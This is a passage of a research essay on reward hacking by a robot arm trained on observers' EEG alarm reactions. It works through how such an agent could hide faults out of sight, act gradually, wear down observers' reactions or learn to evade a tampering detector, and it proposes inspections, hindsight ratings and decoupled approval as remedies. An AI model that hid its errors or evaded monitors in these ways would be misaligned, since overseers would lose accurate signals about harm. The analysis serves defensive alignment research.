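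Selection across episodes can bring the incentive back. Suppose a developer trains ten arms, each with its own observer, and after a month keeps the arm with the best recent score. An arm that happened to make many near misses in the first week may have the best recent score because its observer has stopped reacting.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated an effect of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They studied learners that change the data they will later receive, such as a recommender system whose suggestions alter its users' tastes. In one test, a learner chose between a higher reward now and better conditions later. A learner meant to maximize only immediate reward should choose the first. But when an outer process repeatedly selected among such learners by their performance, they sometimes learned to give up immediate reward to improve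 their later conditions. The simulations involved no bodily reactions, so they support the mechanism but are weak evidence of how often it would arise with real observers.

The effect of fading reactions also depends on whether the agent is rewarded or penalized for them. Lloyd and colleagues argue that smiles, praise and other small everyday rewards quickly lose their power to reinforce behavior. If observers' own smiles fade in a similar way, an agent rewarded for smiles, as in Hibbard's proposal, would lose reward by repeating itself and would have a reason to seek variety. An agent penalized for alarm gains when observers' alarm fades.

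### Fading without an incentive

An observer can also become used to errors that the agent makes by accident. A robot makes many mistakes early in training, when it is trying out different actions. In the example above, after four accidental sweeps, the fifth yields a net gain in reward. An agent that considers only the next reward would never have started sweeping past the glass on purpose, but it now has a reason to continue.

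The agent may need longer to discover this. An algorithm that averages all of an action's past rewards would still count the early penalties, so it would not prefer the sweep until the ninth one, when the total becomes positive. A pause could also restore the observer's reaction before then. The danger is therefore greatest when the same person watches long sessions with many similar errors, which is also when boredom and tiredness are most likely.

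An observer's reaction probably fades by accident more often than by an agent's plan, since accidental fading requires only ordinary learning and an ordinary observer. The agent's records may look the same in both cases, with penalties that shrink while the errors continue.

### Which reactions should count

An alarm reward scores each near miss by the observer's sensitivity at that moment. The model by Kausik and colleagues likewise treats satisfaction at the time as the goal. If the reward instead kept using the observer's reactions from the first day, the agent would gain nothing by wearing them down, but a safe robot would keep losing reward for flinches that the factory worker was right to outgrow.

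Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this dilemma for preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's preferences can change, partly because of the agent's actions. They show that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward an agent for influencing people in ways those people may not want. They also compare eight definitions of what the agent should aim for, and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the agent too cautious.

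Applying this to alarm is an inference. Alarm is the easier case in one respect, because a person's reaction can fade while their opinion stays the same, as the students' continued concern about their photos suggests. That opinion can then serve as a standard for judging the arm. But someone who has worked beside a careless arm for months may also come to care less about broken glasses. Telling them everything that happened, including how the arm changed them, might not bring back their original objection.

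## A worked example: which behaviour earns the most reward

An agent can avoid alarm by taking care, hiding its errors, acting gradually or wearing down the observer. Which of these earns the most under an alarm reward depends on how much alarm it avoids and what the agent gives up to do it.

In the following invented example, a robot arm clears one table after another while an observer wearing an EEG cap watches. Clearing a table is one job. The numbers are only an illustration:

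- A finished job earns 1 point.
- A fault, such as a cracked cup, does 5 points of harm, which the reward doesn't include.
- The agent loses 5 points for every job in which the decoder reports alarm.
- The decoder reports alarm in 70% of jobs with a sudden, visible fault, 35% of jobs with a gradual fault, and 5% of jobs with no fault or an unseen one.

These percentages are close to the results Iwane and colleagues got when they tested a continuous decoder on large and small cursor rotations. The decoder gave false alarms in 4.7% of trials without a rotation. The researchers didn't compare sudden errors with gradual ones, so the 35% is only a stand-in.

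The arm can work in five ways. Fast work takes no extra time but causes a fault in 20% of jobs. Careful work reduces this to 5% but loses 0.4 points for the extra time it takes. Hidden work causes as many faults as fast work, and the arm loses 0.1 points by making a detour so that the faults happen behind a cereal box. Gradual work also causes as many faults, and the arm loses 0.2 points for the time it spends making them develop slowly. Idling gains and loses nothing, because the decoder runs only during jobs.

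For every behavior except idling,

trained reward = 1 − cost − 5 × chance of alarm

true value = 1 − cost − 5 × chance of a fault

The trained reward is the average reward the agent learns to maximize. The true value is the average reward a fully informed observer would give the behaviour. For fast work, the chance of alarm is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18, so the trained reward is 1 − 5 × 0.18 = 0.10. The true value is 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0.

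| Behavior | Chance of a fault | Cost | Chance of alarm | Trained reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 20% | 0.1 | 5% | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Gradual | 20% | 0.2 | 11% | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Careful | 5% | 0.4 | 8.25% | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Fast | 20% | 0 | 18% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Idle | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the trained reward will hide its faults, although the observer would be better off if the agent did nothing. Careful work is the only behavior that the reward underrates. Its faults do 0.25 points of harm per job on average, but it loses 0.41 points to alarm, more than half of that to false alarms.

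The trained reward gives the arm no incentive to take care once it is out of sight. Working carefully behind the box, with a total deduction of 0.5, would raise its true value from −0.10 to 0.25 but lower its trained reward from 0.65 to 0.25.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it ranks any two behaviours in the opposite order from the true reward. In this example, the proxy reverses six of the ten pairs. The paper also proves that almost every proxy is hackable if an agent can choose among behaviours at random with any probabilities, so the label doesn't indicate how bad the result will be.

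*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as training on the proxy that lowers the true reward below the starting policy's. If the arm starts with fast work, learning hidden or gradual work counts as reward hacking. But if it starts out clumsy and causes faults in 40% of jobs, for a true value of −1, learning hidden work counts as an improvement.

### When each behavior wins

The conditions below leave all the other numbers as they were.

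| Behavior | When it earns the most reward |
|---|---|
| Hidden | In the original example, and as long as hiding costs less than 0.50 |
| Gradual | Hiding costs more than 0.50, or the decoder reports alarm for more than 45% of unseen faults |
| Fast | The alarm penalty is below 0.77 points, or the decoder reports alarm for fewer than 15% of sudden, visible faults |
| Idle | The alarm penalty is above 18 points |
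| Careful | Hiding costs more than 0.56 and gradual work costs more than 0.26 |
| Careful | The decoder reports alarm for more than 51% of unseen faults and more than 41% of gradual ones |
| Careful | Care becomes very cheap and very effective |

No single change makes careful work earn the most reward. If the designer removes the cereal box, making hiding impossible, the agent switches to gradual work. Gradual work has a true value of −0.20, even worse than hidden work.

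Raising the alarm penalty doesn't help, because hidden work takes less effort than careful work and causes less alarm. It can even make the outcome worse. With a penalty of 0.5 points, the agent works fast, and with a penalty of 5 points, it hides its faults. It causes just as many faults either way, but the effort of hiding them lowers the true value from 0 to −0.10.

Economists have found similar effects in law enforcement. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) shows that the highest possible fine isn't necessarily best when offenders can pay to lower their chance of getting caught. *Crime and punishment* (Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues, 2013) shows that, in a model of price-fixing cartels, tougher punishment for all offenders can increase crime.

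The penalty can make careful work earn the most reward only if the designer has ruled out both hidden and gradual work, and only if it is between about 4.1 and 7.3 points. Below this range the agent works fast, and above it the agent idles because even careful work loses too much reward to alarm penalties. A designer might want the expected penalty for each visible fault to equal the harm it does, which is 5 points. Since the decoder detects only 70% of these faults, the penalty would have to be 5 / 0.7 ≈ 7.1 points, which leaves careful work with a trained reward of just 0.01.

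Detecting more of the sudden, visible faults doesn't help either. Even if the decoder caught all of them, hidden work would still earn 0.65, and careful work would earn less than before (0.11). Detecting more of the gradual faults is more useful, because the rate only has to rise from 35% to 41% for careful work to beat gradual work. For unseen faults, the rate has to rise from 5% to 51%. A better decoder can't achieve that, though inspections after the job might have the same effect.

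The arm could also become more skilled. If careful work costs c and causes faults in a share q of jobs, it beats hidden work when

c + 3.25q < 0.10

Even if there were no penalty for taking care, the arm would have to cause faults in fewer than about 3% of jobs. An arm that caused so few faults would earn more by working in plain view.

### When the observer's reactions fade

Repeated faults can change the ranking by weakening the observer's reactions. Suppose that the chance of alarm after a visible fault, sudden or gradual, shrinks by a factor k, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The trained rewards become:

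fast = 0.80 − 0.70k

gradual = 0.60 − 0.35k

careful = 0.3625 − 0.175k

| k | Fast | Gradual | Careful | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Fast work earns more reward than careful work once k is below about 0.83, more than gradual work below about 0.57, and more than hidden work below about 0.21. The true value of fast work is 0 at every k, but its trained reward rises more than sixfold as k falls to 0.2. The startle reflex in the neck-muscle experiment faded almost to that level, but ErrPs seem to be more durable.

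Now suppose that each visible fault lowers k by 20% and that the observer's reactions don't recover. If hidden and gradual work are impossible, the agent starts with careful work. After its first accident, k is 0.80, so it switches to fast work, even if it considers only the next job.

If the arm can hide, wearing down the observer is a poor strategy. About 35 jobs of fast work, with seven faults, would bring k below 0.21. But the agent would need about 130 jobs in total to recover the reward it lost along the way, assuming that a fault never causes less alarm than a faultless job. With discounting, the strategy is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.99 per job.

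Recovery would make it even less attractive. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem for recommender systems. People enjoy an item less each time they receive it, and their enjoyment recovers when they receive something else, so a recommender has to plan ahead. The arm would have to plan ahead too, because a period of careful work would let the penalty recover.

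### Hiding that takes preparation

Hidden work earns more reward within a single job, so a short-sighted agent will choose it as readily as one that plans ahead. This changes if the arm must first spend a whole job moving the cereal box into place, for no reward. It then gives up the 0.25 points it could have earned with gradual work, but earns 0.40 more on every later job. An agent will move the box only if its γ is above about 0.38, so one that considers only the next job won't.

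*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect in a simple simulation. An agent was supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ended the attempt when it detected a block going in. The agent could get both blocks into the hole and score twice by first pushing a block in front of the camera. Agents that optimized over enough steps learned to do this, but an agent that optimized only one step at a time, with extra reward for steps that looked useful for the intended task, did not.

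Such short-sighted training could therefore stop the arm from moving the box. However, Farquhar and colleagues note that it can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, and if the box is already in place, working out of sight also takes only one step.

### What a real learner would find

An agent doesn't necessarily learn the behaviour that earns the most reward. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would increase the reward, revealed if the learner would come to favour that behaviour with enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner adopts it. The example shows only that an incentive to hide is present.

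Noise is one obstacle to learning. A job brings either no penalty or a penalty of 5 points, so it takes many jobs to detect a small difference in average reward. For the difference between two behaviors to be twice its standard error, the arm has to try each behavior about n times, where

n = 100 × [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (difference in trained reward)²

and a₁ and a₂ are the chances of alarm. If the arm starts with fast work, this gives:

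| Alternative to fast work | Advantage in trained reward | Jobs needed with each behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.55 | about 65 |
| Gradual | 0.15 | about 1,100 |
| Careful | 0.09 | about 2,900 |

The arm would thus take about 45 times as long to learn that care increases its reward as to learn that hiding does. Live sessions of 60 to 120 trials, like those in Bremen, would be almost long enough for it to learn to hide but far too short for it to learn to take care. These figures apply to an agent that simply compares averages, and other algorithms may learn faster or slower.

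The arm also has to try hiding. If it works behind the box by chance in only 1 job out of 100, it needs about 6,500 jobs to collect 65 examples of hiding. The arm is more likely to try gradual work by chance, but the advantage of gradual work is harder to detect.

In experiments with language models, the time to discovery varies widely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which models could either solve programming problems or exploit a loophole in the scoring. It measured how long each run took to reach the point where at least half of the model's attempts were exploits. Models that used the loophole more often at the start didn't always reach this point sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times.

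More attempts at each problem could make the exploit appear earlier if it is rare at first. If a model uses it in 1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one example, and a batch of 64 has a 47% chance.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model using an AI judge's scores of its answers. They deliberately created loopholes by adding a bonus for a feature such as self-praise or certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 training steps.

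It learned sooner when early answers with the feature also tended to be good. A larger bonus sped up learning but didn't remove this pattern. If robots learn in a similar way, the arm should learn to hide soonest where the best route for clearing the table already runs behind the box.

Agents can also discover a trick abruptly. In one experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), AI models played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembered the earlier games, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Two of the five models never cheated. The other three often needed several games to discover how, but after cheating once they almost always cheated again.

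A learner can also settle permanently on an inferior behaviour. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) analysed a common family of algorithms on problems with a single repeated choice, like this example, in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. They found that, without outside information about which option is best, an algorithm can either learn slowly and be certain to reach the best option eventually, or learn faster and risk never reaching it.

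The risk arises because the faster algorithms can make an option much more likely each time they try it, even if it isn't the best one. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that even with only two options, a learner can end up choosing the worse one forever. Mei and colleagues assume rewards without noise, so their exact result may not hold for the arm.

An arm might therefore continue with fast or careful work even though hiding its faults would earn more, but this might not last. Skalse and colleagues point out that better optimization often changes behavior suddenly. An arm that has worked carefully for months could start hiding its faults after its learning algorithm is improved, even if the reward stays the same.

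## Designs and tests that keep alarm tied to harm

The most direct remedy is to stop scoring the robot arm on the observer's reaction. The arm can instead treat the reaction as a signal to stop, ask or correct itself. Training then doesn't reward it for hiding its faults, however good its learning algorithm becomes.

### Reactions as a prompt to stop or ask

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, built a system of this kind at MIT with a robot called Baxter. A light showed the observer which of two targets was correct. Baxter picked one and began to move toward it while the system collected 0.8 seconds of EEG. If the decoder found an ErrP, Baxter switched to the other target. The system didn't train Baxter on these corrections, so Baxter couldn't learn to avoid them.

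In a later analysis of recordings from four people, the decoder was right 64% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. Baxter's first choice was right in about 70% of trials, so a robot that always followed this decoder would have done worse than one that ignored it. However, people produced a second ErrP when Baxter did the opposite of what they wanted. Accuracy for this second response was 87% when Baxter had wrongly abandoned the right target. A robot could use the second response to undo a bad correction, though Salazar-Gomez and colleagues tested this only on recordings.

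In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had a robot ask for the correct target instead of guessing it. The robot, Baxter, moved a drill toward one of three targets and stopped if the decoder detected an ErrP. The observer then chose the target by flicking a wrist left or right. Observers could also interrupt with a gesture when the decoder missed an error. With seven untrained people, the share of correct targets rose from 69.5% to 97.3%. Achanccaray and colleagues put the accuracy of this system's ErrP detection at around 54%, so most of the improvement probably came from the deliberate gestures. The result still shows that a robot can work well with a poor decoder if it stops and asks.

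Stopping takes time. Trials with a detected ErrP and a gesture lasted 8.2 seconds longer than trials without any intervention. Baxter checked for an ErrP only once per trial, and a robot that monitored the signal continuously would stop more often. The live decoder of Lopes-Dias and colleagues gave at least one false alarm in 13.2% of correct trials. These trials lasted about two seconds, so there was roughly one false alarm for every 15 seconds of correct movement. If each caused an eight-second stop, the robot would spend about a third of its time waiting.

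This delay can also recreate the original problem. If the robot is rewarded for finishing quickly during training, every stop reduces its reward, so it is again penalized for causing alarm. The designer can prevent this by not counting the time spent stopped. Leaving interrupted attempts out of training isn't enough, because the robot would then learn only from attempts that alarmed no one. Stopping on alarm also doesn't prevent harm the observer doesn't see, and an observer whose reactions have faded will stop the robot less often.

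### Judging after the consequences are known

People discover some hidden faults later, so a designer can wait for the consequences before asking for a judgment. *RLHS* tests this idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. The user asks about products whose features only the chatbot can see, decides whether to buy one, and rates the service. When users rated the service right after the conversation, training on those ratings raised satisfaction but made users' decisions worse. One chatbot falsely told a customer who required 8K screen resolution that two products had it.

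In the proposed method, an AI model simulates what happens after the decision, such as the buyer finding out that the screen isn't 8K. The evaluator gives a rating only after this simulation. The simulation may be inaccurate, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

AI models also played the users and evaluators during training. The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the finished chatbots:

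| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how little immediate satisfaction revealed. People liked both chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought.

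For a robot arm, the counterpart would be to show the observer photographs of the whole table from before and after the job, including the area behind the cereal box, and ask for a rating. This should expose hidden faults. It should also expose many gradual ones, because ten tiny pushes of a glass add up to an obvious difference between the two photographs. A deliberate rating would probably work better here than an ErrP, since the evidence described earlier suggests that the brain's response to unexpected feedback depends on the feedback being immediate.

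This application to robots is an inference from experiments with text. A robot can also tamper with real evidence, a problem that the simulated outcomes avoid. An arm rewarded for how the table looks afterwards might learn to hide a cracked cup at the back of a cupboard. Some damage, such as the slow fading of a plate's pattern, also takes longer to appear than any designer will wait.

### Inspections by someone who knows everything

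A thorough inspector checks every cup whether or not anything looks wrong, so inspections can catch hidden and gradual faults even if the observer has stopped reacting. They also provide information that feedback may lack. Lang and colleagues showed that a program that models a person's beliefs perfectly can still be unable to work out from feedback what the person values.

Inspections are expensive, so the designer has to combine a few of them with many cheap reactions. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied a similar problem. They trained language models to answer yes-or-no questions about text, using accurate labels that cost 1 unit each and rough labels that cost 0.1. A much smaller model produced the rough labels. Averaged over five tasks, the best way to spend the budget was:

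| Budget | Best purchase |
|---|---|
| Up to 64 units | Only rough labels |
| 256 to 512 units | Many rough labels and some accurate ones |
| 1,024 units or more | Only accurate labels |

In the middle range, models trained first on rough labels and then on accurate ones did better than models trained on either kind alone.

Reactions could serve as the rough labels and inspections as the accurate ones. But the errors in Mallen and Belrose's rough labels didn't depend on the model in training, whereas an arm that learns to hide its faults makes the observer's reactions less accurate. They sometimes got better results by collecting accurate labels for the examples the model was least sure about, but this technique could backfire here. A model of the observer's reactions would be confident that work behind the box causes no alarm, so inspectors would skip that work. Choosing jobs to inspect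 at random avoids this.

### How much inspection the worked example needs

Suppose that inspectors find every fault in the jobs they check, and that the arm can't tell which jobs those will be. Let x be the probability of an inspection multiplied by the penalty for each fault found. For example, inspecting one job in ten with a penalty of 34 points gives x = 3.4. Each behavior then loses x times its fault rate:

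hidden = 0.65 − 0.20x

gradual = 0.25 − 0.20x

fast = 0.10 − 0.20x

careful = 0.1875 − 0.05x

idle = 0

Careful work earns more than hidden work when x is above about 3.1. But careful work also causes some faults, and it earns less than idling when x is above 3.75. Even between these two values, it earns at most about 0.03 points per job.

The window is narrow because the alarm penalty leaves careful work with only about 0.19 points to absorb the inspection penalty. A lower alarm penalty widens the window:

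| Alarm penalty (points) | Values of x for which careful work earns the most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 to 12.00 |
| 1 | 2.22 to 10.35 |
| 2.5 | 2.54 to 7.88 |
| 5 | 3.08 to 3.75 |
| Above about 5.4 | None |

With no alarm penalty and x = 5, every behavior's reward equals its true value. A designer who adds inspections should therefore lower the alarm penalty rather than keep it as an extra safeguard.

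A wide window also makes learning easier. With an alarm penalty of 5 points and one job in ten inspected at 34 points per fault, an arm that compares average rewards would need about 58,000 jobs of each kind to tell careful work from hidden work. With no alarm penalty and 50 points per fault, it would need about 2,000 to tell careful work from fast work, the closest alternative. A small alarm penalty may still be useful, because reactions come after every job and can warn of near misses that leave nothing for an inspector to find.

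### When the observer isn't looking

A simpler defense against hiding is to treat the lack of a reaction as missing data when the observer wasn't watching. DelPreto and colleagues similarly removed trials from their analysis when participants said they had been distracted. An eye tracker could identify such moments automatically while a robot learns.

Leaving out the alarm term for those moments changes nothing, because a missing penalty adds zero to the total, just as an undisturbed observer does. The designer has to substitute an estimated penalty. In the worked example, fast work in plain view has an 18% chance of alarm. If the designer penalizes every job behind the box as though it had the same chance, the reward for hidden work falls from 0.65 to 0.

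The arm then switches to gradual work, which the observer can see but often doesn't react to. The penalty also stays the same however carefully the arm works behind the box, so the arm learns to stay in view but not to take care when a task requires it to work out of sight.

An eye tracker also can't show whether the observer is paying attention. Heavy workload and boredom can both weaken ErrPs in people who are facing the robot, so the absence of an ErrP in these people is sometimes missing data too.

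### Reactions to behavior the agent didn't choose

An agent has less influence over its feedback if people react to something other than what it has just done. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a method based on this idea. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be, and it learns only from the answer. In the simplest case,

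observed approval = true approval of the action in question + c

where c is any distortion that the agent's real action has caused. Because the agent draws the two actions separately, c is the same on average whichever action it asks about. Tampering with the feedback therefore doesn't make tampering look better than anything else.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks.

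| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it has just taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent can't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval came from a program with accurate knowledge of the task, not from people, and each result averages only two training runs.

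An observer could react to a simulated video of a movement that the arm never makes. The video could show the movement from an angle where no box blocks the view. In Xu and colleagues' maze experiment, participants watched attempts that a search program had prepared, so the learning agent had no control over what they saw. Simulated video is a promising way to keep an agent from hiding damage, as long as the simulation shows that damage.

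It is less reliable against fading reactions. If the observer's reactions to all videos faded equally, the same videos would still cause the most alarm, although alarm would count for less relative to the task reward. But Uesato and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails when an action improves the feedback on that action in particular. Habituation can have this effect, because repeating an error can weaken the observer's reaction to that error more than to others.

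### Shorter horizons and changes in the observer

The short-sighted training that Farquhar and colleagues propose would also remove the incentive to wear down observers' reactions, because doing so benefits the agent only through later rewards. An overseer gives an extra reward for useful steps by scoring how much each step is likely to help in the future.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. With the short-sighted method, the model earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. However, an agent trained this way can't learn good long-term plans that the overseer doesn't recognize as good.

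The overseer's score must not depend on what happens after the step, or the agent can again gain by influencing later events. This conflicts with showing the overseer the table after the job. Showing simulated consequences instead may avoid the conflict, since the method rules out only observed outcomes, not predictions, but no known study has combined the method with simulated consequences.

A short horizon also doesn't prevent reactions from fading by accident. The designer can track this by having the arm make a standard, harmless error from time to time. If the reaction to it falls to a fraction k of its original strength, dividing later alarm readings by k restores the penalty for real errors but also increases the penalty for false alarms. In the worked example, even if hidden and gradual work were impossible, careful work would earn less than idling once k fell below about 0.56.

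Another option is to penalize the agent whenever k falls. None of the studies described here tests such a penalty, and it would also penalize a safe robot for letting its observer relax. Giving observers breaks or replacing them regularly is simpler and doesn't require changing the reward.

### Detectors for gradual errors

Omedes and colleagues found gradual errors with a continuous detector, which suggests that better decoders could make it less rewarding for an agent to work gradually. To train such a decoder, researchers could record people watching many kinds of slow drift and use independent measurements to label when each drift became harmful.

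However, an agent may learn to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognize tampering in their simulated room. They subtracted its output from the agent's reward and ended the episode when the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. In an initial test on an agent trained without it, the network caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained with it eventually tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% without triggering the network. It had learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time.

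This is the closest known example of an agent learning to act gradually to avoid a penalty, although the detector monitored a simulation, not a person's body. It suggests that a fixed decoder for gradual errors would work at first and then lose accuracy as the agent adapted. Researchers would have to keep retraining the decoder on new examples of the agent's behavior.

Uesato and colleagues also suggest using a detector only to decide whether to release a finished agent, so that training can't reward the agent for evading the detector. This protection weakens if developers keep training new agents until one passes, because they may select an agent that the detector can't catch.

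### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether agents learn to lower alarm without lowering harm, researchers need to train an agent on live reactions while measuring alarm and harm separately. For example, a robot arm could clear a table in front of an observer wearing an EEG cap. The arm would be free to work behind a box, vary its speed and repeat movements, and it would receive data on where the observer is looking. Cameras and force sensors would record every fault, including those behind the box, but the learning algorithm would have no access to these records.

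Before training, the researchers should program the arm to work in each of the ways in the worked example and measure the reward each one earns. If careful work earns the most, the setup gives an agent no incentive to cheat, so an agent that stays honest there is little evidence of how agents would behave in other setups. If hidden work earns more, training can show whether an agent discovers it.

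Three other agents would serve as comparisons. One would receive only the task reward, another would lose reward for recorded faults instead of alarm, and a third would learn from alarm but consider only the next reward.

The researchers would also plant errors at random to measure the observer's sensitivity. Lopes-Dias and colleagues planted errors in 30% of trials, with no more than two in a row. A lower rate would be more realistic, since frequent errors keep people alert. The learning algorithm should ignore reactions to planted errors. With 20 planted errors, a 70% detection rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so researchers would need to pool results from many observers.

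With these measurements, they could estimate how many faults the alarm readings imply:

estimated fault rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate here is the one for sudden planted errors at the start of training. The gap between the recorded and estimated fault rates shows how far alarm has drifted from harm. With the numbers from the worked example, the results would be:

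| What the arm does | Alarm rate | Estimated fault rate | Recorded fault rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 8.25% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Hidden work | 5% | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| Gradual work | 11% | 9% | 20% | 11 |
| Fast work, after reactions have halved | 11% | 9% | 20% | 11 |

Gradual work and faded reactions produce the same gap, but the sudden planted errors show which one caused it. The decoder still detects 70% of these errors if the arm is acting gradually, and only 35% if reactions have halved.

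As a second check, the researchers would stop the arm from learning at regular intervals and have someone new watch it. The newcomer should react strongly to errors that the regular observer has become used to, but no more strongly than the regular observer does to hidden or gradual faults. Another group should watch an arm that makes only the planted errors, because these could also weaken observers' reactions.

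| Failure | Evidence that the agent learned it | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Faults move out of sight or to moments when the observer looks away, and the total doesn't fall to match the drop in alarm. The task-only agent shows no such shift. | Faults fall by a similar proportion in and out of sight |
| Acting gradually | The arm spreads the same total deviation over smaller or slower steps, and fresh observers react weakly too | Slower movement comes with a matching fall in recorded faults |
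| Wearing down reactions | The arm repeats alarming errors early, reactions to similar planted errors fade, and the errors continue. The agent that considers only the next reward doesn't start this pattern. | Reactions to planted errors stay stable, or fade just as much with the comparison agents |

If reactions fade equally with every agent, observers are habituating, but the alarm reward isn't teaching the arm to cause it.

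The experiment would have to be long. Lopes-Dias and colleagues collected 360 trials from each participant. By the estimates in the worked example, that could be enough for an arm to learn that hiding increases its reward, if it tries hiding often. The arm would need about 2,200 jobs, or six such sessions, to detect the advantage of gradual work, and each job would last longer than their two-second trials. Researchers could shorten the process by first training the arm on the task in simulation. If the arm didn't learn a strategy in a few hundred jobs, that would be weak evidence that it never would.

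### Consent and safety

Participants in both the Lopes-Dias and DelPreto experiments gave informed consent, and ethics committees approved the studies. Informed consent is harder in the proposed experiment, because observers who know that the arm may learn to hide faults will watch the box. The researchers could tell participants beforehand that the robot will make mistakes, some of them planned, and that the full purpose will be explained afterwards. An ethics committee would have to approve this delay, and participants should be able to withdraw their recordings once they know the purpose. They should also know who can see their brain and gaze data and how long the researchers will keep it.

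The arm must not be able to injure anyone, even if it learns the worst possible behavior. It should handle light objects that don't shatter, with sensors to record impacts that would have broken real cups. Fixed limits on its speed and force, a barrier between the arm and the observer, and a stop button should all work independently of the learning algorithm. A second person should watch the hidden cameras' footage live and be able to end the session, since the observer may be the last to notice a problem.

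Repeated near misses could also leave participants less wary of other robots. Before participants go home, the researchers should show them the errors they missed and explain that their reactions may have faded. Anyone who works beside industrial robots may need a break before returning to work, or should not take part in the most repetitive sessions.
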